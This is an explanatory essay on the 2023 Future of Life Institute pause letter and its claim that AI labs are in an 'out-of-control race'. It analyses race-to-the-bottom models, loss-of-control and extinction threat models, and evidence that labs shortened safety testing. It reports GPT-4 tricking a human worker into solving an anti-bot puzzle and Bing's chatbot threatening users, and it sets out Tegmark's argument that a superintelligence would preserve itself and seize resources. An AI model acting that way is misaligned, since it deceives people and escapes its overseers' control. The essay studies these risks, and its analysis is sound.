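# The "out-of-control race" among AI labs in the 2023 pause letter

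## The letter and its sentence about the race

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter, dated 22 March 2023, to AI labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general AI models. Its central request is that every lab stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

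GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and can therefore hold a conversation, write computer code or sit an exam. FLI wrote that systems of this kind were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing two papers on GPT-4: OpenAI's technical report and a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. When the letter came out, ChatGPT was less than four months old, and Microsoft and Google were hurrying to release similar products.

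FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose it. During the six months, labs and outside experts would write a common set of safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, establish legal liability for harm, and fund safety research, among other measures. General AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people had taken it for a ban on AI research.

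FLI staff wrote the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published online on 31 March. They consulted Russell, the heads of several NGOs, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind GPT-4. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

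Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the letter on 29 March, and FLI had 27,565 by 5 May. A year after the letter's publication, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, put the total at more than 30,000. A few early names were fakes that people added after someone shared the letter on social media ahead of its release; FLI then tightened its checks. Because a small group wrote the sentence about the race and a very large one signed it, it helps to distinguish the two groups when interpreting the sentence.

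### Two things out of control

The sentence ends the letter's first paragraph. Just before it, FLI cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference it held in 2017, for the view that people should plan for advanced AI with a care that matches its possible effects. FLI then says that nobody is doing that planning, even though labs are "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and release "ever more powerful digital minds" that no one, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control".

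The sentence uses "control" twice, about different things. "Out-of-control" describes the race among the labs and means that no one sets its pace or is in a position to call it off. "Reliably control" refers to the AI systems and means that their makers cannot count on them to behave as intended. Neither claim implies the other. Phone makers compete fiercely over a device that their engineers understand very well, while a government laboratory with no rivals can breed a virus that it cannot contain.

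The adverb "reliably" deserves some attention too. In March 2023 GPT-4 did, most of the time, what its users told it to do, and a flat statement that nobody could control it would have been false. FLI's weaker claim is that nobody could depend on this. (Whether "minds" is the right word for such a system is a dispute of its own.)

"Locked in" implies, as neither use of "control" does, that a lab cannot leave the race, or cannot leave without a prohibitive loss, and that if it slows down the others will carry on. If labs were racing out of enthusiasm, one could try to talk them out of it one at a time. But if they are locked in, somebody has to get them all to stop together, which is presumably why FLI wanted all the key actors in the pause.

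FLI wrote, a little oddly, that planning is not happening "even though" labs are racing. This makes the race a reason for planning, since one would expect more care with such systems coming so fast, and there is none. "Because" would have made the race the cause of the neglect, and readers could have concluded that labs would plan properly without competition. The actual wording leaves open whether a lab without rivals would do any better, though a committee probably edited the letter, so it would be a mistake to give one conjunction too much weight.

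The letter also uses a similar phrase with a different emphasis, "loss of control of our civilization". It appears in the last of four questions that FLI puts to the reader. The other three are whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. Control has a third object here, civilization as a whole, and society could lose control to machines or to a handful of executives whose systems work perfectly. FLI then objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means, more narrowly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

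The other phrase comes later, where FLI explains that it wants only a step back from the "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". (A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs one can see but whose inner workings one cannot.) Although "dangerous" describes the race, FLI's objection seems to be to the models rather than to competition itself. The rest of the phrase is about the models, which keep growing and which no one can predict or see inside. The next paragraph of the letter suggests that FLI would not have called a race to small, predictable, transparent models dangerous, because there it asks labs to turn their research toward making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and does not seem to mind if they compete at it.

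### Three readings and two tests

People who accept the sentence can still disagree about the source of the danger. On the *race reading*, the danger lies mainly in the competition, which makes labs take risks that each would avoid if the others did too. On the *system reading*, it lies mainly in the AI systems, which would be unsafe to build even for a single lab in no hurry. On the *combined reading*, the systems cause the harm, and the race determines how much of it anyone prevents.

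We can distinguish the readings with two thought experiments. In the lone-lab test, one lab builds the same systems without any rivals. In the controllable-systems test, the labs race just as hard, but to build systems that people could control. In each case, we ask whether the danger remains.

| | One lab builds the same systems alone | Labs race to build controllable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Race reading | Most of the danger goes | Most of the danger remains |
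| System reading | The danger remains | Most of the danger goes |
| Combined reading | The danger remains, but the lab has time to prevent more of it | It depends on how much effort control takes |

People who hold the race reading are betting that a lab with no rivals and enough time would learn how to make its systems safe, and would then make the effort to do it. Those who hold the system reading think this is a bad bet, at least with current methods.

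The last cell of the table is hedged because people may be able to control a system and still not do it. Control may take months of testing or reduce performance, and a lab with a rival close behind may skip it. If control takes little time and barely reduces performance, racing labs will use it and the danger mostly disappears. If control is slow or reduces performance a lot, the race matters a great deal, even though the systems are controllable in principle. A defender of the race reading expects labs in a hurry to skimp on control in either case.

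The results of the tests also depend on which harm is being tested for. The tests work well for loss of control in the narrow sense, but they give different results for the propaganda and lost jobs in FLI's list of questions. A perfectly obedient system is more useful to a propagandist than an erratic one, so someone worried mainly about propaganda will say that the danger remains under the controllable-systems test, and may say so without caring much about the race.

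### What FLI had in mind

The letter gives mixed results on the tests. Its main principle is that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. That condition concerns the system, so it applies to a lab with no competitors as much as to a lab with ten. FLI's footnotes also suggest a focus on the systems. Of the twelve works it cites for the risks of AI, none has competition or a race in its title, while two have alignment (the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) and a third has "the Problem of Control". Titles are weak evidence, though, since a book on superintelligence can have a chapter on races. But FLI also describes the labs as "locked in" a race and insists that all key actors pause together. This suggests that it saw the race as part of the danger, since a group worried only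 about the systems could have asked each lab to stop for its own good.

The FAQ of 31 March strengthens both sides. FLI stresses that it speaks there for itself and not for the signatories, so the page is better evidence of what the drafters meant than of what anyone else did. FLI writes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all acknowledged the risks. It believes that "they themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to go on, and that a public commitment by all labs would relieve that pressure. Its central hope, stated elsewhere on the page, is that companies now racing each other will use the pause to coordinate. This matches almost word for word the race reading, in which the labs would choose caution if the others did.

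A passage in the same FAQ fits the system reading just as closely. In answering whether other countries would catch up, FLI says that among the largest developers nobody "wins" by launching, "or even developing", systems that are super-powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. If developing such a system is no victory, then a lab that had left every rival behind would still gain nothing by building one. The examples of harm on the page also fit this reading. FLI mentions a model for designing medicines that researchers repurposed to design biochemical weapons, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. None of these needed a race between labs, although a race might make such things more frequent.

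FLI's two claims fit together a little awkwardly. If a lab would itself lose by building an uncontrollable system, it already has a reason to stop, whatever its rivals do, and can act on it without an agreement. Competitive pressure affects only labs that expect to gain something by continuing, so the question is what they expect to gain.

Tegmark offered an answer in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), a Semafor interview conducted six months after the letter's publication. He compared the labs to drivers heading at full speed for a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge. Many of them also believe that when they reach it they will have so much power that they can turn round and stop everyone behind them. Thick fog covers the cliff, so nobody knows where the edge is. This comparison removes the awkwardness, since labs can believe in a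 prize that does not exist, or reach for real money a few yards before the drop. It also fits the combined reading better than either of the others, because the cliff would be there even for a single car, but its driver could go slowly through the fog.

In the same interview Tegmark came close to answering the lone-lab test: "if anyone builds out of control super intelligence, we all go extinct". He added that it makes no difference whether one is American or Chinese. Tegmark (2023) had already given his reasons in April, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He argued that a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, would try to preserve itself and gather resources if its goals differed from ours. People might die out as a side effect, much as the West African black rhino died out because humans had other uses for its habitat and horns. Later in the essay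 he lists four things that developers were once advised not to do with powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give outside programmers access to it, and start an arms race. A lone lab could make the first three mistakes. The fourth matters, he writes, because an arms race rewards speed over safety and makes it hard for well-meaning executives to stop, since "no player can pause alone".

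Aguirre's essay on the letter's first anniversary has a different emphasis. He writes about the companies' haste, lobbying and commitment to competitive advantage, and concludes that safety will have to come from lawmakers. But he explains that the letter's title uses the word "experiments" because the people who train the next generation of models cannot tell in advance what abilities or risks those models will have. He also recommends investing in "narrow and controllable" systems, which clearly answers the controllable-systems test, since he supports building systems that people can control.

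All this puts FLI on the combined reading, with the systems as the source of harm. In his blog post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the letter alongside a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Aaronson reports that Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go nearly far enough and that the scaling-up of AI should stop entirely. This is a pure form of the system reading, on which a six-month truce between labs makes little sense unless six months are enough to make the systems safe, and Yudkowsky did not think they were.

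### What the signatories had in mind

The best evidence on the people who merely signed comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two MIT students. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection. They received 37 contributions, about one for every four emails, and spoke in person with 21 signatories; people with less time could fill in an online form. The respondents included retired professors, active researchers, law scholars and company heads from five continents. The sample is small, the paper is coursework without peer review, and not every figure in it is reliable (it gives the letter more than 50,000 signatures within two months, against FLI's 27,565). Still, the interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, and nobody else seems to have asked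 them so early.

Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. (Tegmark told Albergotti that he had not expected an immediate pause either; he had wanted to make it respectable to discuss slowing down.) A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, of Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. But they agreed that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted to get that across to developers, regulators and the public.

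Several interviewees thought AI development was moving too fast because the companies were racing one another. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and once spent a year at OpenAI, attributed everything to competition, by which he meant money but also "incentives toward power". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said that the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but feared a winner-take-all contest and did not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Perilli disagreed, saying that a group of researchers would hardly be an obstacle to someone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance of delivering AGI.

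Most of the fears Struckman and Kupiec heard were about the systems, and they trace nearly all the fears to the fact that nobody knows how the models work. As an illustration, they describe Russell asking Bubeck, lead author on the "sparks" paper, whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own, and Bubeck replying, "we have no idea". Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist in Sweden, said that engineers were building systems too complex for them to understand and control, and using them anyway. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), said more precisely that a designer writes down an objective without knowing beforehand what the system will find to satisfy it best, and that the result may not be what anyone wanted.

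Two of the interviewees come close to taking the lone-lab test. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, does not think it safe for anyone to develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argues that if there were even a 1% chance that such a system would wipe out humankind, nobody should build it, and that argument applies even to a single lab. Isola would be more comfortable if the work went on only in research settings, which suggests he thinks much of the danger comes from commercial competition. But he admits that research and industry are hard to separate, and he is among those who raise the idea of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. So although Isola blames competition more plainly than the other interviewees do, he does not trust the technology to be developed without supervision even if there were no race.

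We can't tell from the study how many signatories agreed with Koppel and how many with Isola. Neither of its forms has a question about competition between labs, so we have only what people happened to bring up. The students also had their own theory. They frame the paper around Moloch, the devouring god of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, using his name for competitive pressures that drive people toward outcomes nobody chose, and they return to him throughout. By their own account, Tegmark was the only signatory who used the name, and he used it in a podcast. This framing may give readers too strong an impression that the signatories mainly feared the race.

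Bengio advised on the letter's text as well as signing it. In April 2023 he wrote, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year before, but two things had changed. AI systems could now converse so well that a person might take them for another person, which is roughly the test for machine intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Commercial competition had also, in his words, "increased tenfold" since ChatGPT, and he saw a real risk that companies would rush to build giant models and abandon the habits of transparency and open science they had built up over a decade.

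He most feared what people with bad intentions, or people who did not grasp the consequences, would do with tools like GPT-4 and their successors, especially in political disinformation. This was a different harm from the one in the sentence about the race. He considered it very dangerous and far more likely than GPT-4 becoming autonomous and threatening humanity. The letter did not claim that GPT-4 would do so, he wrote, and such a claim would have been technically wrong. He did not dismiss the risk of systems that turn harmful despite their programmers' aims, and saw no guarantee that nobody would build one in the foreseeable future, but he counted them among the longer-term risks, which are harder to predict.

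Bengio therefore gave unusual answers to the tests. Systems that people can control did not reassure him, because the wrong people might control them. A lone lab with no rivals would not reassure him either, because he considered the concentration of power in a few companies or countries a danger in itself, to democracy and to global security. That concern hardly figures among FLI's reasons. He also remarked that markets need competition, not monopolies. The race still worried him. He had little hope that the big companies would slow down voluntarily, and he suspected that many people inside them were hoping for regulation that would bind everyone equally. As things stood, he wrote, the less cautious players had the advantage, because they could get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight.

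## How competition among labs could lead to loss of control

Bengio's complaint about the less cautious players is a rough version of the main argument for the race reading. A lab that puts less effort into safety moves faster, its rivals cut their safety effort to keep up, and eventually one of the labs loses control of what it has built. This requires labs to react to one another, and there is good evidence that they did in the four months before the letter.

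### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and it had a million users within five days. In December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. Microsoft announced on 23 January 2023 that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, though at first only selected testers could use it. The next day Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that the race was starting that day.

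Both launches went wrong quickly. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, released its chatbot Claude. Microsoft then disclosed that the Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, the day before the date on FLI's letter.

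All this is good evidence of a race to release products but weaker evidence of a race to build more powerful models, because much of what the companies released that winter had been built before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months earlier. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let only a limited number of people try it. The main change after ChatGPT was that the companies became more willing to release such systems to the public, although the money that followed would pay for larger ones.

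OpenAI had already described this problem in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card, a document about a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. In a short section headed "Acceleration", OpenAI wrote that it was particularly concerned about "racing dynamics", which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. This was one of the reasons it gave for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustments before launching GPT-4.

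OpenAI also asked forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, how changes to the launch would affect the risk of acceleration. They predicted that a further delay of six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental and published no figures for the size of either effect. It added that, in its recent experience, a quiet launch has a limited effect when a model has new abilities that are easy for people to use. From a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by increasing demand for competitors' products there.

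OpenAI went ahead without the extra six months, and eight days later FLI asked for a pause of the same length. The proposals differed, since the forecasters considered delaying the release of one finished model, while FLI wanted every lab to stop training larger ones. But the card shows that the leading lab went ahead even though it took the danger of a race seriously and had been advised that waiting would help.

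### The race to the bottom

Four years before the letter, three OpenAI researchers explained how a lab could end up acting against its own better judgment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with the advantages of coming first. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who will later find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. Safety work takes time and money that the company could have used to get there sooner.

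Suppose that one lab cuts its testing. Its expected place in the race improves and every other lab's gets worse, so each of the others has a reason to make a similar cut. Once they have all done so, the order is roughly what it was at the start, but every lab is building a riskier system than it wanted to. The next cut works the same way. In the extreme case, the labs keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner.

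This race to the bottom is a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the labs cooperated by keeping up an acceptable level of safety effort, yet each lab expects to do better by not cooperating. Labs that cooperate can still compete freely on everything else.

Askell and colleagues give a condition for when it is rational for a lab to cooperate. Let *p* be the probability, in the lab's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the lab's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it is careless alone, and *d* if both are careless. The lab should be careful if

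*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The lab's choice depends heavily on *c*, the payoff for being careless while the rival is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 4, *b* is 0 and *d* is 1. If *c* is 5, the condition becomes 4*p* > 4*p* + 1, which is never true, so the lab will cut its safety effort however much it trusts its rival. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, the condition becomes 4*p* > 2*p* + 1, so the lab will be careful as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. This is a stag hunt, which is much easier to get out of because trust is enough to make both labs careful.

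People who speak of a race between labs do not always say whether they mean a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. FLI's belief that the labs' leaders would like a pause describes a stag hunt. Alessandro Perilli, who signed the letter but did not expect researchers to stop anyone with a chance at AGI, seems to have had a prisoner's dilemma in mind. A close race pushes labs toward the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab with a rival just behind or just ahead has more to gain from a small cut in safety work.

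Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In AI these pressures are weaker. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developers can hardly measure it. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. And since a company cannot pay out more than it owns, it may give too little weight to a very large disaster. The pressures are weaker against loss of control than against most other harms. A chatbot that insults its users loses customers the same week, but customers will not cancel their subscriptions over a small chance of catastrophe that they cannot estimate.

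The argument assumes that labs benefit from coming first, which is not obvious. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars have argued that they often do better than pioneers. If this is true of AI, labs would gain less from speed and have less reason to skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction. They add that the race may have no finishing line, in which case labs would compete indefinitely to stay ahead of one another. A lab would still gain from speed even then, especially if the labs are close together.

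### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability* *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a *safety level* *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

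A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds an AI that works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill counts relative to skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that builds on the model, interprets *μ* as the difficulty of developing the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe.

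Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *Δ*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the gap by skimping, which means going below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most *s* − *Δ*, and that is also the most it can expect to gain. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So overtaking pays only if

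*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if its lead is greater than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula and give the same explanation, that at this level of safety the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

At enmity 1, then, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 it is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same leads give 60% and zero. The leader is not reckless in any of these cases. At enmity 1 the second team drops its precautions altogether and still loses, and the leader goes just low enough to stay in front of it. (When enmity is below 1, *Δ*/*e* is strictly speaking the most safety the leader can afford. A second team that abandoned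 all precautions anyway, which costs it nothing as long as it loses, would push the leader down to *s* = *Δ*.)

The race usually gets more dangerous with more teams, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so if *μ* is 1, the gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

Armstrong and colleagues' other main result, which surprised them, is that danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and tends to rise as teams learn more. The percentages below follow from their formulas with enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2.

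| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win when there are more teams.

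Other modellers have changed these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and careful developers spend more and move more slowly than careless ones. Only the careless developer bears the risk, so the model fits a faulty product better than a loss of control that would affect everybody. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research adds to a danger that all the firms share, and in models of this kind that danger can itself lead rivals to hold back.

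Armstrong and colleagues' model is a clear statement of the race reading, but it cannot serve as an argument for it because it assumes that a lone lab is perfectly safe. A team in the model can always choose complete safety at the expense of speed, and a team without rivals has no reason not to. Someone who holds the system reading will reply that nobody knows how to reach a safety level of 1, and that the best available might be 0.3 even for a lab with unlimited patience. Racing could then lower safety only from 0.3 to 0, and the rest of the danger would exist without a race. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, avoid assuming that a lone lab is safe. They call race dynamics a "risk amplifier", which makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe but is not itself a kind of risk.

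### Speed without cutting corners

Racing can also be dangerous when no lab cuts its safety effort. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain this with a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, the level of its most capable AI so far, and a safety range, the highest level it could develop or use safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. If racing makes the frontier advance twice as fast, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety research. They will therefore know less about how to make AI safe at any given level when they reach it. A lab that notices the problem would have to hold back its capabilities for a while, which is difficult during a race.

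Gan (2026) quantifies a similar idea in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three labs each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and choose how much of the rest to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up each month, and a year's worth reduces the danger at every later stage to a little over a third of what it would have been. Labs that race finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

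Gan separates two reasons for the difference. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it ignores most of the danger its speed creates for other labs. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90% of the gap in risk, but this share depends on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25%. Each lab races harder when there are more labs. When one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partway.

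In Gan's model, if a rule made every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times as much as before, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. The figure is this high partly because of how Gan set up the model. Half of the learning comes with time, however much computing power labs use, and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. Someone who thinks safety research can make good use of more resources than the model assumes will put less weight on delay.

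The inputs call for even more caution, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the labs' sensitivity to the contest so that they race at the speed he has assumed. His model therefore shows how much of the danger competition could account for if labs went that fast and AI were that dangerous, but it isn't evidence for either assumption.

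Gan calculates that if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities at once, all of them would slow to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowing how far ahead a rival is, which lets a lab judge how much it must skimp to win. Sharing the research itself removes the lead that skimping would have gained. Gan concedes that real labs publish late and keep some of their work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

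### Shorter tests and short leads

If labs do race to the bottom, we would expect them to spend less time on safety as competition increases. The best-known evidence is a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 on OpenAI. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, says testing time fell from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, OpenAI's next large model.

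The Decoder also relays complaints about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could misuse its models, for instance to make biological weapons, by training them further for such tasks, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Some testers had worked on intermediate versions rather than the released ones, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

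The comparison with GPT-4 overstates the change. OpenAI describes the six months as including safety research and repeated adjustments as well as testing, so they are not directly comparable to a few days of evaluation. GPT-4 was also not private for the whole period, since people were using an early version in Bing for the last five weeks. Even allowing for this, the tests clearly became shorter as the models became more capable, although one would want them to become longer. The witnesses agree on this trend.

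It is harder to say whether competition was the cause. The sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's lab. One tester, whose words Windows Central reprints, gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company without competitors would also want to meet demand quickly, but it could make its customers wait because they would have nowhere else to go.

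Short leads also matter because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months. The lead has continued to change since, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first.

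In the model, a lead is a fraction of the time complete safety would take, so a lead in weeks can't be used directly. If complete safety took a year, a seven-week lead would be about 0.13, and at enmity 1 the chance of disaster would be around 87%. If it took seven weeks or less, the leader could make its system completely safe without being overtaken. Whether the data are alarming therefore depends on how long it takes to make a system safe, and we can't learn that from any ranking.

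The figures count models rather than labs, so one OpenAI model overtaking another counts as a change of lead, and the labs' own leads must be longer than seven weeks on average. They also cover only released models. A lab may have a much better model in-house, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this by letting capabilities become visible only after a delay. The gap between countries is wider than the gap between successive leaders. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. If short leads make labs skimp on safety, American labs are under more pressure to do so from one another than from China.

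However, competing labs sometimes share what they know about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) collects examples. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that pays for independent safety research and has a voluntary arrangement for exchanging information, although few details of it are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors, ran their safety tests on each other's models. Felstead thinks labs would do more of this if they did not worry about antitrust law, which can make agreements between competitors illegal.

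Labs may also compete on safety. Anthropic hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which labs copy one another's precautions. In September 2023 it published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. Labs also have some financial incentive to improve safety, because business customers like reliable systems. But customers mostly pay for safety they can notice, such as fewer errors and fewer embarrassing answers, and a lab can compete on those while skimping on tests for rare and catastrophic failures. Safety policies also place little burden on a lab until they require it to wait, and some promises to pause include an exception if a competitor does not pause. These examples refute the idea that competition always drives safety down, but competition may still reduce the more expensive kinds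 of safety work.

### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics object to the word "race" itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no one is racing, because it makes people feel insecure, discourages them from cooperating and gives them an excuse to cut corners. Such talk can therefore start a real race. They were thinking mainly of governments. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the United States and China, and found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence.

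Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree about China, which they say "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They show how far the idea of a race has spread in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. They advise the United States not to provoke an unnecessary race.

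This objection to FLI's sentence only partly succeeds. FLI wrote about labs, not countries, and the evidence of a race among labs goes beyond rhetoric. It includes the launches of early 2023, the concerns OpenAI raised in its own system card, and the testers who said they had to hurry because of competitors. FLI also used the word "race" to get people to stop, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared rhetoric that would encourage them to win.

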